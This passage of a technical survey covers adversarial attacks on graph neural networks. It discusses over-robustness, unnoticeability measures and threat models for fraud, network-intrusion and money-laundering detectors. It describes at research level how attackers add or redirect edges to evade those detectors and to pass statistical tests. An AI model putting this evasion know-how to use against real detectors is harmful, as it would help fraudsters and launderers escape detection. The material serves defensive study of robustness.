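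The table gives this share as a percentage for a budget equal to the target's degree. The weak attack links the target to the nodes of the other class with the most similar features, so that a model's prediction is less likely to change. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) is an ordinary neural network that ignores edges.

| Model | Weak attack, K = 0.5 | Weak attack, K = 2 | Nettack, K = 0.5 | Nettack, K = 2 |
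|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 35.6 | 19.3 | 26.4 | 19.2 |
| GraphSAGE | 32.3 | 16.9 | 17.7 | 9.9 |
| Graph attention network | 29.2 | 15.7 | 15.1 | 5.4 |
| GCN | 30.3 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9 | 10.3 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| Label propagation alone | 13.7 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 4.2 |

Under the weak attack, every GNN comes close to the MLP, which never changes its prediction however many edges the attacker adds. Over-robustness grows with the budget. It is much lower under strong attacks, which usually change the model's prediction before the true label changes. Under a greedy version of PR-BCD that uses the model's own gradients, the GCN's over-robustness at K = 0.5 is only 7.6%.

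Part of the gap arises because the Bayes classifier uses the labels of the target's neighbours, while these GNNs receive only features and edges when they make a prediction. If a new neighbour belongs to the other class but has features typical of the target's class, a GNN has little chance of detecting the difference.

Label propagation supplies the missing labels by spreading them along the edges:

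Y′ ← αSY′ + (1 − α)Y

S is the adjacency matrix scaled by node degrees. Y holds the known labels and the GNN's predictions for the other nodes. At K = 0.5, this step raised the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1% and reduced its over-robustness. At K = 3, where features matter more, it lowered accuracy from 94.0% to 93.2%.

Over-robustness can also change which model looks most robust. When edges to nodes of the other class were added at random, label propagation always ranked as the least robust method by the usual measure. After Gosch and colleagues excluded edits that changed the node's true label, it ranked as the most robust for K up to 0.5. Under strong attacks, the two measures gave consistent model rankings.

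Robustness certificates raise the same problem. At K = 1, adding three edges changes the correct label for 47% of nodes. If a certificate guaranteed that every node keeps its originally correct prediction under any three edits, the model would disagree with the Bayes classifier on some allowed graph for about half of the nodes.

### Signs of over-robustness on citation networks

Nobody has a Bayes classifier for Cora-ML, so Gosch and colleagues looked for indirect signs. They added edges from a test node to nodes of one other class, most similar first, until the GCN changed its prediction or they reached 128 edges. For half the nodes that started with one edge, the prediction stayed the same after more than ten additions. In each of four citation networks, when only a few training nodes had labels, the prediction for nodes with one edge stayed the same through more than 40 additions on average.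 This average uses, for each node, the other class that needed the most edges.

One real citation probably should not outweigh ten or more to another field. But choosing similar neighbours favoured the model, as did choosing the hardest rival class in the second result. Gosch and colleagues only conjecture that the predictions that withstand the most added edges are over-robust. A GCN can keep its prediction through many additions in this test and still change it after the worst single addition, because the two tests use different edges.

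Adding label propagation made the GCN on Cora-ML follow such edits sooner, at almost the same accuracy (86.7% compared with 87.1%).

### The case for keeping these budgets

The synthetic graphs have two classes, and their edges form independently once the classes are fixed. Real graphs come from unknown processes, so the percentages for K = 1 may not hold for Cora. The results were similar on synthetic graphs with a power-law degree distribution, but those graphs also had two classes and the same kind of features.

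Features alone may also settle the label. At K = 5, even a budget of the degree plus two changed the right answer for only 9% of nodes. Real graphs vary in how close they come to this. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2022), an MLP labelled 62% of Cora's test nodes correctly, compared with 86% for the best robust GNN on the clean graph. On a co-purchasing network, the figures were 84% and 93%. Edges therefore carry a lot of information about Cora's labels, at least for these models.

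But the features given to a model may be only a small part of what determines the label. A paper's subject depends on its full text, not just a list of words, and a forged citation doesn't change it. Edits don't change the true label in the synthetic graphs either, because each node gets its class before it gets any edges. An edit changes only which class the evidence supports.

Whether a model should change its prediction after an edit depends on why the edges changed. If someone forges links to disguise a node, the true label stays the same, and a model that keeps its prediction is right even though it meets the definition of over-robust. Gosch and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which an attacker takes over a social media account and tries to stay undetected. The new edges are then evidence of a real change, and a model that ignores them misses it. These cases can't be distinguished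 by counting edges, so anyone defining a threat model needs to state which one it covers.

Attacks with a large budget are also useful as worst-case tests. If an attacker can forge six edges, the system's owner needs to know that six edges will flip the label, even if any classifier relying on the same data would make the same mistake. This result shows how far the owner can trust the data, but it doesn't show that the GNN has learned a poor rule, and a better GNN may not solve the problem.

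### Preserving degrees does not preserve labels

Some researchers add statistical conditions to the limit on the number of changed edges, such as Nettack's test on the degree distribution. Gosch and colleagues use a swap to show that this test can't guarantee that the label survives. The swap removes an edge i–j within one class and an edge u–v within the other, and adds i–v and u–j. All four nodes keep their degrees, but each loses a neighbour from its own class and gains one from the other.

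In the worked example, each such swap lowers the target's log-odds by 2.88. Two swaps take them from 3.38 to −2.38, which changes the correct label but leaves every node's degree the same. Repeating the swap can turn a homophilic graph into a heterophilic one with the same degrees. In experiments on the power-law graphs, Nettack's degree test made almost no difference to the measured over-robustness.

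Degree assortativity, the tendency of nodes to connect to others of similar degree, has the same weakness. If i and u have equal degrees, and so do j and v, the swap leaves assortativity unchanged. Even effective attacks change it by less than 1% on Cora and PubMed.

### Homophily unnoticeability

Homophily is more closely related to the label, because it compares a node with its neighbours. Chen and colleagues define the homophily of node u as

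hᵤ = cos( Xᵤ, Σⱼ Xⱼ / √(dⱼdᵤ) )

where the sum runs over u's neighbours, d is a node's degree, and cos measures how closely two feature vectors point in the same direction. An attack is homophily-unnoticeable if the distribution of these values over all nodes shifts by no more than a set limit.

Chen and colleagues designed this condition for node injection. An attacker can imitate any added edge from u to v by injecting a node between them with suitable features. The attacker can then adjust those features to do more damage, but Chen and colleagues prove that in a simplified GNN each adjustment either makes the injected node less similar to the target or leaves the similarity unchanged. A defence that cuts edges between dissimilar nodes can therefore easily remove the injected ones.

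For example, suppose a target has features (1, 0) and two neighbours that each have features (0.8, 0.6), and all neighbours have equal weight. The target's homophily is 0.80. Linking the target to an existing node with features (0.6, 0.8) lowers its homophily only to 0.74. Linking it instead to an injected node with features (−1, 0) lowers its homophily to 0.45. The injected node's only neighbour is the target, so its own homophily is −1.

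Values like −1 form a visible tail in the distribution. Edge modification produces no such tail because it adds no nodes and can use only existing features. It caused only minor changes in the distributions that Chen and colleagues plotted.

The condition makes a large difference to injection attacks. Chen and colleagues added a reward for high homophily among the injected nodes to the attack's objective. A basic gradient attack without this reward lowered the accuracy of the best similarity-based defence on Cora only from 85.7% to 83.1%, but adding the reward brought accuracy down to 52.6%. The experiment didn't test whether true labels survived.

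The condition does little to restrict edge modification. Gosch and colleagues argue informally that their weak attack can satisfy it and still change the target's true label. In a large graph, some nodes of the other class have features typical of the target's class, and linking the target to them barely changes its homophily. For a low-degree target, one or two such links are often enough to change the true label.

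### Measures that attackers can satisfy

*On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested whether such conditions restrict an attacker at all. Jo, Hwang and colleagues examined four tests: two on degrees, one on homophily and one on clustering, which is how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other. Using PGD on Cora, they generated four times as many candidate edges as the budget allowed. They then added these edges one at a time, always choosing the one that raised the test's measure least.

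This lowered the four measures by 64% to 100%, while reducing the attack's effect on accuracy by at most two percentage points. The attack became more effective on two of the measures. All four stayed near zero until the attacker had added edges equal to between 5% and 12% of the number in the graph, and none was statistically significant below 10%.

These were attacks on a whole graph. Six edits at one node are about 0.1% of Cora's edges, so a test of the whole distribution is very unlikely to detect them. Passing such a test therefore gives very little information about a single-node attack, and even less about the target's true label.

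Jo and colleagues propose a learned measure, HideNSeek, as a replacement. They train a model to distinguish the graph's existing edges from random unconnected pairs, while discarding existing edges that look suspicious. The model then scores every edge, and the measure is the probability that an original edge scores higher than one the attacker added. A value of 0.5 means the model does no better than chance. For PGD edges on Cora, the value was 0.87, compared with 0.81 for a simple comparison of features. Unlike the older measures, HideNSeek usually gave a clear signal when the number of added edges was only 2% of the number originally in the graph.

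HideNSeek evaluates individual edges, which makes it better suited to small attacks, although Jo and colleagues didn't test it on single targets. It detects added edges, so it can't detect attacks that only remove them. It also measures whether an edit looks suspicious, not whether the label is still correct. The true label may stay the same after an obviously fake edge is added, or change when a plausible new edge reflects a real change in the node. Jo and colleagues note that the reference-classifier approach of Gosch and colleagues does address the label, but is hard to extend to real graphs because the best possible classifier is unknown.

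## Fraud and intrusion detection: which edges an attacker can add or remove

Most of the attacks so far treat every pair of nodes as equally easy to connect or disconnect. In security applications, edges record friendships, network traffic or payments, and an attacker controls only some of them. Some detectors in these applications classify edges instead of nodes.

### Friendships with different prices

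*Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure* (Wang and Gong, 2019) studies an attacker who owns fraudulent accounts in a social network and wants a detector to label them as normal. Each node is an account, and each edge is a mutual link, such as a Facebook friendship. How hard it is to change an edge at a fraudulent account depends on who controls the account at the other end.

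| Account at the other end | Cost of adding or removing the edge |
|---|---|
| Another of the attacker's accounts | 1 |
| A normal user's account that the attacker has hijacked | 10 |
| Any other normal user's account | 100 |

With a total cost of 100, an attacker can add 100 links among their own accounts but only one link to a stranger. Wang and Gong stress that the numbers only illustrate different levels of difficulty. They assign the same cost to adding an edge as to removing it, whereas the cost-aware certificates of Schuchardt and colleagues use different costs for the two operations.

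Let Pᵤᵥ be 1 if the attacker changes the edge between u and v, and let cᵤᵥ be the cost. The attack looks for the cheapest set of changes:

minimise over P: Σ cᵤᵥPᵤᵥ, with every target mislabelled and Σᵥ Pᵤᵥ ≤ K at every node u

K is a local budget that counts additions and removals together. It can represent, for example, a platform's limit on the number of friends. There is no fixed global budget, because the attack minimises the total cost.

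The main victim, LinLBP, is not a neural network. It gives each known fraudster a starting score of θ, each known normal user −θ and everyone else 0. It then repeats

p ← q + wAp

where q holds the starting scores, p the current ones, and w is one fixed weight for all edges. An account with a negative final score counts as normal. Linking a fraudster to accounts with negative scores therefore lowers the fraudster's own score.

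Wang and Gong chose which edges to change to make LinLBP misclassify its targets, then ran other classifiers on the edited graph. The table shows the percentage of 100 fraudulent Facebook accounts that each classifier labelled as normal, with up to 20 edge changes per account. The targeted accounts formed a connected group.

| Method | No attack | All edges cost the same | Cost depends on who controls the account |
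|---|---|---|---|
| LinLBP | 0 | 94 | 68 |
| Random walk | 3 | 92 | 63 |
| DeepWalk with a classifier | 4 | 71 | 45 |
| GCN | 5 | 54 | 45 |

The attack transferred to the GCN, but less well than to the random-walk method, which spreads scores similarly to LinLBP. Nettack, which uses a GCN-like surrogate, did better on the GCN (64%) and much worse on LinLBP (22%). Both comparisons used equal costs.

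Realistic costs weakened the attack but did not stop it. The attacker made 1,934 changes at a total cost of 25,349, so at most 236 of them, about 12%, could have involved normal users whose accounts the attacker hadn't hijacked. The rest involved accounts under its control. About four-fifths of all the changes added edges.

The fraudsters in the Facebook graph are synthetic. Wang and Gong copied the network of normal users, labelled the copies as fraudsters and joined the two halves with 10,000 random edges. They also used a Twitter graph with 21 million users, in which the fraudsters were accounts that Twitter had suspended. The attack on this graph made LinLBP miss 85% of a connected group of targets under the realistic costs.

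### Network traffic that an intruder can only add to

In network intrusion detection, the nodes are network endpoints, and each edge is a flow, a summary of one communication between two endpoints. An intruder who has taken over a machine wants the detector to label the machine's malicious flows as harmless.

Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024), in *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that such an intruder can only add edges. A compromised machine can start new communications, which the system that records traffic will turn into flows. Removing a recorded flow would require access to that system or to the software that builds the graph, which are among the best-protected parts of a network. In their experiments, one new communication from the compromised machines was usually enough to reduce detection drastically.

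Whether this counts as edge modification depends on how the detector represents the traffic. Many GNNs can't use edge features, so some detectors convert the flow graph to a line graph, in which each flow becomes a node and two flows are joined if they share an endpoint. Suppose a compromised endpoint with 12 flows opens a new flow to an endpoint with three. This adds one edge to the flow graph but a node with 15 edges to the line graph, so an attack that fits a one-edge budget in the flow graph is a much larger node injection in the line graph.

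*Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (Galli, Venturi and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence for E-GraphSAGE, a detector that classifies edges in the flow graph. E-GraphSAGE computes a vector for each endpoint from the surrounding flows and labels a flow using the vectors of both its endpoints. An intruder who adds a flow can therefore change the labels of other flows at the same endpoint without altering those flows.

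The intruder doesn't know the model's settings or training data and can't see its predictions. Galli and colleagues simulated this intruder by adding 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 flows from compromised machines to random endpoints. In separate tests, they added harmless flows, malicious flows, or flows from up to 1,000 new nodes.

The defence is a form of adversarial training. The detector first trains for 100 rounds on clean traffic. For another 100 rounds, it also trains on copies of harmless flows whose endpoints have been replaced by some of the least-connected nodes. The originals stay in place, so the copies act as added edges. The method takes little computation because, unlike the adversarial training of Gosch and colleagues, it doesn't search for the most harmful edges.

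The largest improvement was for Menti, a botnet (a network of infected machines under common control). When the intruder added harmless flows, the average detection rate was 0.027 for the ordinary detector and 0.926 for the hardened one. Both detectors found every Menti flow on the clean graph, so the average of 0.027 can't include the test with no added flows. If both averages cover the other five tests equally, the ordinary detector found at most about 14% of the malicious flows after a single addition, and the hardened detector found at least 63% in every test.

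Galli and colleagues report the best result for Menti and substantial gains for four other botnets, but no hardened detector was perfect. Performance on clean data barely changed. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, went from 0.959 to 0.962 across the five botnets.

Detection often recovered as the intruder added more edges, because the added malicious flows formed a pattern that was easier to recognise. The lowest detection rate up to each budget is therefore a better measure of robustness than the average. Adding new nodes had an effect only when the intruder added more than 100.

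These results don't show how the defence would perform against an intruder who chose the most damaging destinations. The training examples also resemble the test attacks, and Galli and colleagues warn that adversarial training generally works only against attacks like those used in training. For the tests under attack, they report only detection rates, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

### Payments that a launderer can redirect

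*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) studies graphs in which accounts are nodes and every payment is a separate directed edge. Two accounts can have many parallel edges, each with its own amount and time. In the paper's money-laundering datasets, more than 91% of payments are between pairs of accounts with several payments in the same direction.

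An adjacency matrix of zeros and ones can't record a change to one of these parallel payments. Heijmans and colleagues therefore use an incidence matrix, which has a row for each account and a column for each payment. The column contains −1 for the sender, 1 for the receiver and 0 for everyone else. To attack it with PR-BCD, they let the receiver take fractional values:

old receiver: 1 − pⱼ; possible new receiver i: pⱼQⱼᵢ

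where pⱼ is the probability of redirecting payment j and Qⱼᵢ is the probability of choosing account i if it is redirected. Suppose the attack redirects a payment with probability 0.4 and would choose account C 75% of the time and D 25% of the time. The column then has 0.6 for the old receiver, 0.3 for C and 0.1 for D, while the sender's entry stays at −1.

The budget Δ is the number of payments that get a new receiver. The sender, amount and time stay the same, and so does the total number of payments. Each change removes one edge and adds another, as in *Blackknife*.

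In the first experiment, a model labels nodes by whether each account belongs to any of 11 patterns, such as a cycle of payments, in synthetic graphs with 8,192 accounts. The measure is PR-AUC, the area under a curve that plots precision (the share of alerts that are correct) against recall (the share of positive cases found). Redirecting up to 10% of all payments, or about 4,900, lowered the average PR-AUC from 99% to 80%. After adversarial training, it fell only to about 88%.

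Some of this damage may come from counting correct predictions as errors. The attack scores predictions against the original graph's labels, but redirecting a payment can break the cycle that gave an account its label. A model that no longer reports the cycle would then be right. The attacker could also redirect anyone's payments, which a real launderer could not do.

The second experiment uses IBM's synthetic money-laundering data, in which each edge is a payment labelled legal or illicit. The attacker can redirect only illicit payments, and only to accounts involved in illicit payments. The illicit label still applies to a redirected payment because it is still a transfer between criminals.

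The budget is a percentage of the illicit payments in the test data. One dataset has 1,611 of these, so a 50% budget allows about 805 changes, less than 0.1% of all test payments. Only about 10 million combinations of payment and new receiver are permitted, so the attack can consider them all at once instead of sampling blocks.

On the two datasets tested, the attack lowered PR-AUC by up to a fifth of its original value. With budgets of 5% or less, PR-AUC fell by less than 5%, so the attacker had to redirect a substantial share of its payments to do much damage. Random redirection did much less harm. After adversarial training with a 20% budget, an attack with a 50% budget lowered PR-AUC about as much as random redirection did in the undefended model.

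The results varied with the model. On a second architecture, a 50% budget lowered PR-AUC by about 3% on one dataset and 24% on the other.

Even the restricted attacker knows the model's weights and directs all 6,357 criminal accounts in the larger group, including some whose first illicit payment comes later. A single gang would probably control far fewer accounts. The experiment also measures performance over all payments, so it doesn't show how many changes would hide one chosen payment.

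### The permission objection

Several researchers argue that edge modification is unrealistic because attackers rarely have permission to change existing edges. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) calls such changes impractical because attackers have limited access to the nodes involved. *Resisting Graph Adversarial Attack via Cooperative Homophilous Augmentation* (2022) gives the example of social networks, where manipulating other users is often impractical but creating new accounts is feasible. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* makes the same argument about attackers who can create new entities but can't alter historical records.

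The objection is strongest against attacks that delete other people's edges or connect two strangers. It is weaker against attacks in which an existing fake account makes a new link, which counts as edge modification even though it leaves old records unchanged.

Node injection still requires permission on a network where both users must accept a friendship. The attack in the *Target-Aware* paper always connects its new node to the target, who would have to agree, just as with an older fake account. *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes* (2020) reports that attackers who can't make this link do much worse. *A Low-cost, High-impact Node Injection Approach for Attacking Social Network Alignment* (2023), which concerns matching users across networks, also assigns a much higher cost to links with existing nodes than to links between injected ones. Wang and Gong use the same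 ordering for edge modification.

One reply to the objection is that attackers hijack accounts, which lets them add and remove friends as the owner could. Wang and Gong's cost of 10 represents the effort of taking over such an account, although their attack changes only the account's links to the fraudulent accounts, not its links to other normal users.

Attackers also control some edges from the start. A launderer decides where to send money before the bank records the payment, so redirecting it takes only the ordinary right to make a payment, not the ability to edit the bank's records. The "clean" graph here is the one that would have existed if the launderer had not tried to avoid detection.

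A third argument for studying edge modification is that it provides a worst-case test. A robustness proof that covers more edits than a real attacker could make also covers that attacker, but a successful attack may rely on edits the real attacker can't make. Heijmans and colleagues similarly justify their white-box attacker as giving a conservative estimate for weaker attackers. As with any white-box attack, the estimate is conservative only if the search comes close to the worst case.

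Heijmans and colleagues also tested an attacker who could redirect any payment to any account, a setting they call implausible. With a budget of 10% of all payments, this attacker lowered PR-AUC by 39% to 70%, depending on the dataset. Random redirection lowered it by 19% to 64%. On one dataset, the budget allowed about 86,000 changes, while the restricted attacker could make at most 805. The larger falls are therefore weak evidence of what launderers could achieve with their own payments.

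### When the deletion budget should be zero

A deletion budget of zero is correct if the attacker can't keep any edge out of the detector's graph without giving up its own aim. Let C be the edges of the clean graph that the attacker could keep out, either by erasing them or by never creating them. Let M be the edges it needs for the crime itself. The edges it can remove are

C \ M

meaning those in C but not in M. If this set is empty, the attacker can't delete anything, and d = 0 describes it exactly. If the set has r members, a limit of d = r allows every possible deletion, and a smaller limit needs some further justification, such as cost.

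Suppose a compromised machine has 12 flows, five that the intruder needs and seven from ordinary work. The intruder can't erase recorded flows. If it leaves the ordinary work running, it can withhold only the five flows it needs, so C \ M is empty and d = 0. If it could also stop the ordinary work, C \ M would contain the other seven flows. The additions-only model of Venturi and colleagues therefore assumes that the intruder doesn't suppress legitimate traffic.

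*Practical Attacks Against Graph-based Clustering* (2017) attacks Pleiades, a system whose graph edges record which internet domain names malware looks up. The malware creates these edges, so its author can easily add or remove them. The paper also describes an edge that an attacker can't remove. An infection through a malicious email attachment must read at least one file, so the attacker can't remove that operation from a graph of the computer's activity.

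| Application | Edges the attacker can remove | Deletion budget |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion detection, with ordinary traffic left running | None | Zero |
| Fraudulent social-network accounts | Links at its own and hijacked accounts | Above zero |
| Money laundering | Payments it can send to another account instead | Above zero, with one addition for each removal |
| Malware domain lookups | Lookups the malware can do without | Above zero |

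A separate argument for leaving removals out is that they may do little harm. This depends on the model and has to be tested, whereas the argument from C \ M depends only on what the attacker can do. The exhaustive test of single edits on Cora supports leaving removals out for Cora, but not for a payment network.

The number of edge changes depends on whether the graph allows parallel edges. Suppose account A pays B three times, then redirects one of those payments to C, which it has never paid. In a graph that records only whether A has paid B, this is one addition and no removals. In the graph that Heijmans and colleagues use, which has a separate edge for each payment, it is one addition and one removal. A deletion budget of zero would therefore allow the change only in the first graph.

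Edge additions are harder than deletions for both smoothing certificates and exact verifiers to handle, so setting the deletion budget to zero doesn't necessarily make robustness easier to prove.
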